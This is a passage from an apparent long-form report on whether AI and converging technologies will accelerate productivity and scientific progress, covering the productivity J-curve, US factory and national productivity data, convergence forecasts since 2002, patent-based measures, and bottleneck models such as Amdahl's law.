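Old buildings are one reason for a delay. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) propose another: how statisticians measure output. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train its staff and redesign its work. National accounts mostly don't count this effort as investment, so the firm seems to be producing less with the same resources. Later the firm benefits from know-how that nobody counted as an input, and its productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

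Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, the firm takes 10 workers off production to reorganise the work around a new technology. In year 3 they return, and the firm makes 110 units.

| Year | Goods | Uncounted investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
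| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 106 |

*An invented example.*

In the last column, the 20 units of effort count as an asset, like a machine. Once the asset is in use, an assumed annual charge of 20 percent for its return and wear takes 4 units from the 110, leaving 106. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, while the corrected figure stays level and then rises by 6 percent.

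The dip would be much smaller in a whole economy, because firms adopt at different times. If 5 percent of production is at the stage of years 1 and 2, measured productivity is 0.5 percent too low. If a different 5 percent is at that stage the next year, measured productivity is still 0.5 percent too low, but its growth rate is correct. Uncounted investment therefore lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output.

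Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017 when uncounted investment in computer hardware and software is included. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, so it widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Between 2007 and 2019, output per hour grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly than its average since 1947, so the widening gap could explain less than half of the shortfall. In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also found a small but growing effect from AI.

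### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses. They combined Census Bureau surveys on AI use in 2017 and 2021 with performance data for tens of thousands of manufacturers. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

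That could mean that struggling plants were more likely to try AI. To check, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not affect its productivity in any other way. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting, not to well-prepared firms that would have used AI anyway.

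These losses seem mostly real rather than a fault in the statistics. AI users accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut jobs. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Brynjolfsson also worked on this study, but its results differ from his earlier explanation. If adopters really are producing less, better accounting will uncover less hidden growth.

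Businesses that survived the dip tended to grow faster afterwards. At younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2021. Because this comparison includes only survivors, it makes the recovery look better than it was for all adopters. McElheran and colleagues also don't know when each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip lasts.

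*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8 percent of plants in a mandatory survey of about 28,500 used any AI in 2021. The share was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used AI. Adopters tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics already, so AI too depends on earlier investment. The survey predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is a poor guide to how many firms use AI now.

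### The national figures in late 2026

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest rate since 2020, but a single quarter means little. The first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent, and Newsroom America reported a first estimate of 1.4 percent for the previous quarter.

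The same thing had happened a year earlier. Batten reported in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised the figure to 5.2 percent. The Bureau must have lowered it again since, because the 2026 figure is the highest since 2020. Over the following four quarters, productivity grew by only 2.4 percent.

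| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

*US nonfarm businesses, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.*

Total output in the same sector grew by 2.6 percent over the year, slightly below its average of 2.7 percent since 2019. By late 2026, both series were still within their earlier ranges. Productivity growth had recovered from a weak decade to roughly its post-war average. In manufacturing, where electric motors had their greatest effect, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year and had grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

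Some narrower figures look more unusual. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year, and workers' share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect both if AI were starting to replace labour, but neither shows that it is. Several years of corporate productivity growth at that rate would be much stronger evidence of a transition.

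None of these figures separates AI's effect from that of other causes. Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 percentage points a year higher than in the previous business cycle, but that average includes three years before ChatGPT. Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have reorganised around it.

A modest contribution from AI would also be hard to see. If AI saves workers a fifth of their time on a tenth of their work, output per hour rises by about 2 percent. Spread over four years, that adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is less than the difference in annual growth between the last two business cycles.

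### A coming surge or a slow spread

People who expect a surge can argue that AI is where electricity was before 1919, and that firms are paying to reorganise now and will see the gains later. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may improve quickly, but they think its economic effects will take decades because people, firms and institutions change slowly.

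The factory record supports both views, at different scales. Manufacturing productivity jumped within a decade, while national output per head stayed near its trend. Productivity could therefore surge in a few industries that use AI heavily while the economy as a whole changes gradually.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much firms must reorganise before AI raises productivity. A factory owner in 1905 needed a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires. AI that could do a whole job might also fit into an existing firm more easily than AI that does parts of many jobs, so faster improvement in AI could reduce the reorganisation needed. But the manufacturers in McElheran and colleagues' study lost output even though many already had modern digital systems.

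### What would count against the delay theory

Supporters of the delay theory can excuse any absence of growth unless they say when the delay should end. Perez's deployment period has the same weakness. David later explained that the comparison with electricity showed only that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge had to follow.

Computers have since provided a partial test of the theory. US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s but slowed again after 2003. By contrast, David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. If the 1990s rise was the delayed gain from computers, supporters of the theory have to explain why it was so brief. Blaming the later slowdown on another round of reorganisation would make the theory almost impossible to refute.

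The most direct test for AI is to follow the early adopters. If plants that used AI in 2021 are no more productive than similar plants by the early 2030s, counting those that closed, then the initial dip in the J-curve will not have been followed by the predicted rise.

The claim that rapid growth is already happening but missing from the statistics is easier to check. For the statistics to miss one percentage point of growth a year for five years, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of output each year, reaching 5 percent in the fifth. Five percent of US output is more than a trillion dollars a year, and most of it would go to staff time, training and consultants' fees. Surveys of firms could detect that much spending, and if they found much less, the official growth figures would be roughly right.

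Factory productivity took off in the decade after electric motors came to supply more than half of factory power. The result most damaging to the delay explanation would be productivity still growing at about 2 percent a year a decade after most firms had rebuilt their work around AI. Delay would then no longer be a reasonable explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly could also be refuted, and sooner, because it would be very hard to reconcile with national productivity growth of 4 percent or more for several years in a row.

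## Forecasts of converging technologies since 2002

Forecasters of convergence expect several technologies to speed each other up, whereas electrification was one technology spreading through many factories. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It forecast that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge.

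The argument for convergence started from the fact that genes, transistors and the working parts of nerve cells all have structures a few billionths of a metre across. Scientists had recently gained good tools for studying and building things at that scale. If the same tools work on all of them, a discovery in one field should transfer easily to the others. Backers of the idea also saw it as a possible successor to the US government's nanotechnology programme.

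From the start, "convergence" had two meanings. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, used it both for rapid progress in several fields at once and for growing connections between them, although either can happen without the other.

### Scoring the predictions

The 2002 report listed twenty applications and looked about twenty years ahead. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* compared the report's tone to a 1950s magazine article on the wonders of the year 2000. In *Survey of NBIC Applications*, Bainbridge (2006) asked 26 contributors to the project to estimate when those twenty applications and fifty others would be achieved. Their median estimates put nine of the original twenty after 2022, beyond the report's twenty-year horizon.

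Many of the predictions are too vague to score, such as factories "organized around converging technologies". Six of the clearer ones are below.

| Prediction | Median date | Position in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, anywhere can instantly get information tailored to them | 2015 | Chatbots tailor answers, but roughly a quarter of the world is offline | Late |
| Wearable sensors tell everyone about their health and nearby pollutants | 2015 | Watches that track heart rate are common; pollutant sensors are not | Late |
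| Teams work easily across distance and language | 2020 | Video calls and machine translation are routine | Right |
| Many people carry an AI adviser that helps them with feelings and decisions | 2025 | Many people use chatbots on their phones this way | Right |
| The human body is more durable and resists ageing better | 2025 | US life expectancy has risen by only about a year since 2006 | Wrong |
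| Sequencing anyone's genome is affordable, so people fully understand genetic differences in performance | 2035 | Sequencing became affordable about twenty years early; the understanding has not followed | Half right, early |

The two forecasts that clearly succeeded were about computing and communications, and the one that clearly failed required changing the human body. Sequencing is a success for biotechnology, but cheap data did not bring the understanding the contributors expected. This looks more like information technology outpacing the other fields than like four fields merging.

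The contributors expected fast connections between brains and machines to transform factory work and driving by 2030, but in 2026 brain implants are still mostly in small clinical trials. The last date on their list was 2085, when they expected machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. AI already does much of the intellectual work that people in 2006 thought would need such a machine. These enthusiasts for convergence therefore badly underestimated AI, the field on which the current argument depends.

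Even if every predicted product had appeared, that would have been weak evidence for convergence, because fields can produce such products without speeding each other up.

### The forecast today

Recent forecasts have changed the list of technologies and given AI the leading role. The 2025 OECD chapter studies synthetic biology, neurotechnology, quantum technologies and the observation of Earth from space. Its evidence is mostly examples, and few of them measure speed. One satellite uses AI to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest, which saves transmission capacity but doesn't make satellites improve any faster. In an example that does measure speed, an automated system at the University of Wisconsin–Madison engineered proteins three to six times faster than the university's human researchers. The chapter concludes that AI is a critical driver of convergence but says that understanding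 its role "remains a frontier of research".

The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, makes the stronger claim that technologies are "accelerating in parallel" in eight domains: AI, computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence, quantum technologies and energy. The report divides these domains into 238 components and narrows the possible pairings to 23 patterns that already had established applications and recent breakthroughs. A list chosen this way can't show how often combinations succeed, because it leaves out the failures.

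The report also draws on expert opinion, case studies and a survey of 2,000 executives. One case is a system that detects infections spreading between hospital patients by combining machine learning, genome sequencing and patient records. It saved as much as $700,000 over two years. The system is useful, but it combines existing tools, so hospitals could build it even if progress in all three had stopped. A projection that annual shipments of humanoid robots will grow from 18,000 in 2025 to over a million by 2030 is easier to test. Shipments would have to more than double every year.

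The Forum and Capgemini's 2026 follow-up, *The New Logic for Competitive Advantage*, followed five combinations of technologies, including surgical robots and automated laboratories, through five industries. It found that combining technologies often removes one bottleneck and creates another, usually where digital systems meet physical ones. For instance, lightweight materials and better chemistry made lithium-ion batteries practical, but then charging speed and the supply of critical materials became the constraints. Hospitals adopted surgical robots faster once manufacturers designed them to fit existing operating rooms. These findings resemble Jones's argument about weak links and give little reason to expect general acceleration.

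Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, makes the most forceful case for convergence in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). He argues that AI and synthetic biology lead a cluster of technologies, including robotics and quantum computing, that advance one another. He relies on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and on falling costs, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome. Falling costs are better evidence than lists of products because they measure a rate of progress. But the cost of sequencing fell fastest between about 2008 and 2011, before modern AI could have contributed much. The two fields improved in the same period, but the falling cost doesn't show whether either caused progress in the other.

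### Four explanations for a shared acceleration

Several technologies might speed up in the same decade by coincidence. If each field has the constant hazard of 2 percent a year used earlier, there is a 15 percent chance that at least two of four unconnected fields begin a transition in a given decade. For eight fields, the number on the World Economic Forum's list, the chance is 44 percent. A joint acceleration therefore becomes more likely to happen by chance as technologies are added to the list, even though it looks more impressive.

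The fields could also be accelerating together because they share an input. Cheap computing helps nearly every kind of research, and low interest rates make it easier for biotechnology, quantum and space companies to raise money. If so, the fields should slow down together when the input becomes scarce. They may even slow each other down, since a boom in one can take chips, engineers and investment from the rest.

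AI might instead help the other fields while they do little to improve AI. In that case, each field should speed up after its researchers adopt AI, mainly in the steps that AI can perform. The gains would continue only as long as AI kept improving without much help from the other fields.

The strongest forecasts depend on mutual feedback, in which faster progress in biology or quantum computing also speeds up AI. This feedback can operate alongside the other three mechanisms, so evidence that the fields share an input or that AI helps the others neither supports it nor rules it out.

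### A simple model of feedback

A pair of equations shows why the return link matters. Let x be the level of biology and y the level of AI, and suppose that each improves at a rate proportional to the level of the other:

dx/dt = ay  
dy/dt = bx

Here a measures how much AI helps biology, and b measures how much biology helps AI. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = abx. The solution is a growing exponential with rate √(ab) plus a shrinking one that soon becomes negligible, so both fields end up growing at the rate √(ab). If b is zero, AI stays where it started and biology grows linearly.

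The table starts both fields at 1 and sets a at 0.1.

| Return link (b) | Long-run growth rate | Biology after 50 years | AI after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls towards zero | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1% a year | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.2% a year | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 10% a year | 148 | 148 |

Because of the square root, making the return link a hundred times weaker cuts the long-run growth rate only to a tenth. But a weak link takes a very long time to have much effect. With b at 0.001, biology after half a century is only 6 percent ahead of where it would have been with no return link. Evidence that a link exists is therefore of little use for forecasting the next few decades without an estimate of its strength.

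The model leaves out AI's effect on its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of this loop already operates, with AI companies reporting faster internal research. If a term cy is added to the second equation, AI grows exponentially at rate c even if b is zero, and biology eventually grows at the same rate while contributing nothing to AI. With c at 0.1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.01, biology's contribution to AI raises the long-run growth rate only from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. AI could thus cause rapid growth in several fields without convergence in the sense of mutual help.

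Both versions assume that progress never gets harder, though it did in chipmaking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this difficulty in a model of many linked research sectors. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, or infinite output, within six years.

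That simulation needs very little automation outside software, so general acceleration may be possible even if biology and quantum computing contribute little to AI. However, the six-year figure depends on the assumed strength of the feedback loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and that AI has long had them. It uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the much stronger case in which AI can speed up its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

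### How strong the return links are in 2026

Quantum computing has done little for AI so far. AI helps quantum researchers correct errors and control qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits, but the OECD calls the benefits in the other direction "largely theoretical". Researchers have tested combined quantum and AI algorithms only on small problems. Neural networks process enormous amounts of data, which is hard to load into quantum computers, and qubits keep their state for only tiny fractions of a second. Filippo Vicentini, a physicist whom the OECD cites, reports that researchers have lowered their expectations for quantum AI. He is more optimistic about tasks that need little data but a lot of calculation. One proposed use is for a quantum computer to produce a simpler description of a chemical reaction, which an AI model could then analyse with less computation.

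Artificial neural networks, an important idea in AI, were first loosely modelled on nerve cells in the 1940s, but faster progress in biology today doesn't obviously speed up AI. Computing with proteins or DNA might link the two fields more directly, but the OECD describes protein-based computing as exploratory and far from practical use.

Spaceflight supplies training data for AI. NASA and IBM trained their Prithvi model on about 4.2 million samples of satellite imagery, and it can map floods and fill in areas hidden by cloud. Such data improves AI for observing the Earth but has little bearing on AI in general. Several companies have proposed data centres in orbit, which would link spaceflight and AI more strongly if they came to supply a substantial share of AI's computing power, but nearly all of that power is currently on the ground.

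The strongest technical feedback loop is between AI and computer hardware. Better chips make AI more capable, and AI helps engineers design chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an earlier example of this kind of loop, in which better chips ran better chip-design software. That loop operated throughout the decades of steady doubling in chips, so feedback can sustain growth at a constant rate for a long time without accelerating it.

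Other fields may contribute more to AI's progress through money than through science. A drug company that earns more because of AI can buy more AI services, and the AI company can spend the revenue on computing power. Any industry that pays for AI, including banking and advertising, can contribute this way, so the effect isn't specific to quantum computing, synthetic biology or space. Those fields would contribute in proportion to what they spend on AI, and quantum computing and spaceflight are small parts of the economy.

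On current evidence, AI is speeding up other fields and its own development, while the scientific links from quantum computing, biology and space back to AI are weak. The links from quantum computing and biology would be stronger if a large quantum computer made AI training much cheaper or if biological hardware outperformed chips at some important task.

### Measuring convergence from patents

Researchers can use patents to look for links between fields without relying on hand-picked examples. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) describes three approaches: counting patents that carry the classification codes of two fields, following citations from patents in one field to patents in another, and comparing the words used in patents from different fields. Those who count codes often use the International Patent Classification. *AI-Enhanced Multi-Dimensional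 Measurement of Technological Convergence through Heterogeneous Graph and Semantic Learning* (2025) explains that this system groups patents by technology rather than by industry.

Raw counts of shared codes can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Suppose that, out of 100,000 patents, 1,000 carry an AI code and 1,000 carry a biology code. If the codes were independent, about 10 patents would carry both. If the number of AI patents then rose to 10,000 while the total stayed the same, about 100 would carry both, even though the fields were no more connected. Dividing the actual count by the expected count solves the problem in this example. In real data, however, inventors in some fields patent much more readily than those in others, and *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* describes even such adjusted measures as biased for this reason.

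Counting new pairs of codes can mistake older combinations for new ones at the start of a record. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) treats a pair's first appearance in US patents from 2002 to 2022 as a new technology. About a third of its new technologies (68,909) appeared by 2003. If the search for earlier appearances also began in 2002, many of these pairs must have been older combinations. Code counts also depend on how patent offices classify inventions, and revising the classification system can itself create new pairs.

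Patent citations have a direction, so they can in principle show whether AI helped another field or was helped by it. But patent examiners add a large share of them, so a citation doesn't prove the inventor used the earlier idea. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) adds that patent laws and examination procedures affect citation flows, making them hard to compare across periods and fields. It instead measures links between 128 sectors by comparing the wording of the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021. This avoids relying on citations added by examiners, but similar wording doesn't show which field helped the other.

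The best patent evidence of links between fields comes from forecasting. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) found that fields connected by citations tend to grow together, and that including these connections substantially improved forecasts of patenting growth in data not used to fit the model. This suggests that fields do not develop in isolation, but it is weaker evidence that they drive each other's growth, because connected fields may also share customers, funding or computing tools. Patent counts also don't measure how much faster, cheaper or more capable a technology has become.

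A more relevant patent study would measure whether AI patents' citations to work in quantum computing, biology and spaceflight have risen faster than patenting in those fields. If they had, researchers would still need to check whether AI improved faster as a result. Much AI research is never submitted for a patent, so even if the trend were flat, those fields might still be contributing more to AI.

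## Artificial intelligence and its use in research

AI has the leading role in current forecasts of convergence, but it has had long quiet periods. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had achieved far less than promised, and Britain cut most of its university funding for the field. American military funders also became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research. Funding rose again in the early 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. These programs were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again.

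Neural networks, on which nearly all current AI depends, were out of favor for even longer. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output is close to the desired one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not perform some very basic tasks. Researchers knew how to train larger ones by 1986, but most of them preferred other methods for the next quarter of a century. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

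### Steady inputs and uneven results

Computing power grew throughout these quiet periods. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose nearly 6,000-fold between 1987 and 2012. The internet meanwhile supplied data. The Toronto network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that nobody could have assembled cheaply in 1987. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, attributes the success of large neural networks mainly to better hardware and more data. Results and funding were therefore stable during these periods, while computing power and data kept growing.

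In this case the hazard rate probably did rise during the quiet years, because computing power was accumulating. But to predict the transition, a forecaster in 2005 would also have needed to know how much computing a useful neural network required, and nobody knew that. More computing also didn't guarantee that any particular method would succeed. Expert systems could use the same ever-cheaper chips but never regained their earlier importance.

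The quiet was never complete, either. Chess programs kept improving through both funding collapses, and one beat the world champion in 1997.

The 2012 result was also a smaller jump than its fame suggests. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. At that pace, the 2012 improvement equalled a little over four years of progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The larger change came afterwards, when companies began to spend heavily on neural networks. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months since. The steady growth of cheap chips thus led to a transition in the amount of computing used to train each system.

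### What AI could do by late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, publishes a set of difficult mathematical problems called FrontierMath. When the first problems appeared in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and by October 2026 a single model had solved 98 percent of it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so this measure will look stable from now on, however much AI improves.

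Progress in other skills has been fast but uneven. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch also combines many tests into an index with no fixed ceiling. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where the rival model Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

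AI has also begun to settle open questions in mathematics and physics. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Linford also reports, in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, that in November a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in three days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

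The contrast between 18 years and three days exaggerates the speed-up, because a problem can stay open for decades while hardly anyone works on it. Two attempts at the same task make a better comparison. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents completed in 11 days in September. In November Fable 5.2 built one in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. That is about nine times faster, though a complete version was already public by then.

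### How AI can speed up other fields

AI can help researchers choose what to make. A small protein might be a chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, which gives about 10^130 possible chains. No laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them. *AI in Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes AI mainly as a tool for searching such large sets of combinations. This description addresses the basic weakness of the combination models of technological growth, which leave out the effort of trying combinations that fail. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins to attach to chosen targets, and that 35 of the 322 tested in a laboratory did so.

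AI can also predict the result of an experiment, which sometimes makes the experiment unnecessary. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known protein structures to predict structures that nobody had measured. In other fields AI writes the software that analyses data, or translates a mathematical argument into a form that a computer can check.

AI can also run laboratory equipment. A language model chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Hao, Xu and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) that such systems have helped some chemists and materials scientists run more experiments.

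The gains from AI vary greatly by field and stage of research. *AI in Science* contrasts biology, which has plentiful data, with physics, where surprising observations that might lead to a new theory are rare. It also finds that AI helps more with design than with deciding which questions to ask.

### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the strongest claims about AI and science in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that biology and medicine would then advance as much in five to ten years as they would have in 50 to 100 years with only human researchers.

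His argument rests on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
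- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than resources.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

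This evidence comes almost entirely from successes. Scientists who make one great discovery get better funding and students, which helps them make another. Gene editing may have taken so long because biologists lacked imagination, or because they first needed other tools. A fair test would include clever ideas that failed because the experiments they needed were too slow or expensive.

The effect of faster discoveries on total progress is also uncertain. If major discoveries cause half of the progress in biology and become ten times as frequent while the rest continues at its old pace, total progress is 5.5 times as fast. Amodei gets a larger figure because he thinks most other advances in biology and medicine follow from these discoveries.

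In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse also think AI could speed up technology in general, bringing a century of progress in less than a decade. They base this on the amount of research effort rather than on particular discoveries. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and making models more efficient. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, another year of such growth would multiply total research effort many times over.

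An obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity in the US economy halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often just to keep growth steady. Over a century, effort would have to rise about 200-fold. To fit all of that century's research into one decade, effort during the decade would have to average almost 400 times today's level. (This assumes that ten times the effort always produces ten times the results.)

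Something that grows 25-fold a year grows more than 400-fold in less than two years, so if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about AI's growth, harder ideas would delay their century of progress only briefly. The more serious objection is that research involves more than thinking.

### The limit set by slow steps

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI can do 60 weeks of that work 20 times faster. Those 60 weeks shrink to 3, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 43 weeks and goes about 2.3 times faster. In general,

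speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, the term p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). With p at 60 percent, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 5 times faster | AI 20 times faster | Infinitely fast AI |
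|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |

*How many times faster the whole project goes.*

Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. AI that works 20 times faster than people would have to do about 95 percent of the work, and AI of any speed would have to do at least 90 percent.

The formula assumes that nothing else about the project changes. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also lets researchers move money to the tasks that remain. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links, though both stress bottlenecks.) Suppose a third of a laboratory's budget pays for tasks that AI makes instant and free. By Amdahl's law, research goes 1.5 times faster. But the remaining tasks now get the whole budget instead of two-thirds of it. If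 that makes them 1.5 times faster too, the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. In the 100-week project, moving the money raises the speed-up from 2.3 to 3.5 and the upper limit from 2.5 to 6.25.

More money doesn't speed up every step of research. A larger budget can pay for more trials at the same time, but it can't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Amdahl's law is a better guide than Jones's model to delays caused by waiting, while Jones's model is better for delays caused by cost.

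In Jones's model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks and take a third of the budget. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks people still do and became infinitely good at them, research would go at most 4 times faster. If it took over 90 percent of those tasks, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least half of them.

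These figures depend on how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. Jones relies on a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that the typical field was close to the case Amdahl's law describes. The study compared researchers of differing ability, not people with machines, so its evidence is indirect. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own subject. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

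Bottlenecks also apply a second time outside the laboratory, because industries where research stays slow become weak links in the wider economy.

### Automating the slow steps

Amodei agrees that research has bottlenecks, and he lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and social customs, and the limits of physics. Cells need time to grow, for example, and animal experiments can take months. But he imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that does more than analyse data. It would design experiments, direct people and robots to carry them out, and invent better methods. Over time, he argues, it could find ways around many of the bottlenecks, perhaps by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells or by making clinical trials more efficient.

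The formula gives a speed-up of 2.3 for the 100-week project if AI does 60 percent of the work 20 times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast raises this only to 2.5, but extending it to 90 percent of the work at the original 20-fold speed raises it to 6.9. Two people can therefore agree about how intelligent AI will become and still disagree greatly about the pace of science, if one expects it to take over laboratory work and the other expects it to stay on the computer.

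New methods take time to establish. Before doctors could rely on a test in cells instead of a trial in patients, researchers would have to show that the two gave the same answers, which itself requires trials in patients. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still did a large share of the important tasks.

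Some delays have little to do with research itself. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* repeats a comparison between adding AI to science and adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue. If scientists spend months waiting for grants, ethical approval or peer review, faster analysis won't shorten those waits. AI could help process applications, but only if institutions allow it.

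The AI researcher François Chollet raises a different doubt in remarks quoted by the blog Noahpinion. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because improvements matter less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He accepts that individual people have not quite reached that point. The autumn's proofs suggest there was still a lot of room for improvement in mathematics, where answers depend almost entirely on reasoning. They don't show how much room there is in fields where researchers lack data.

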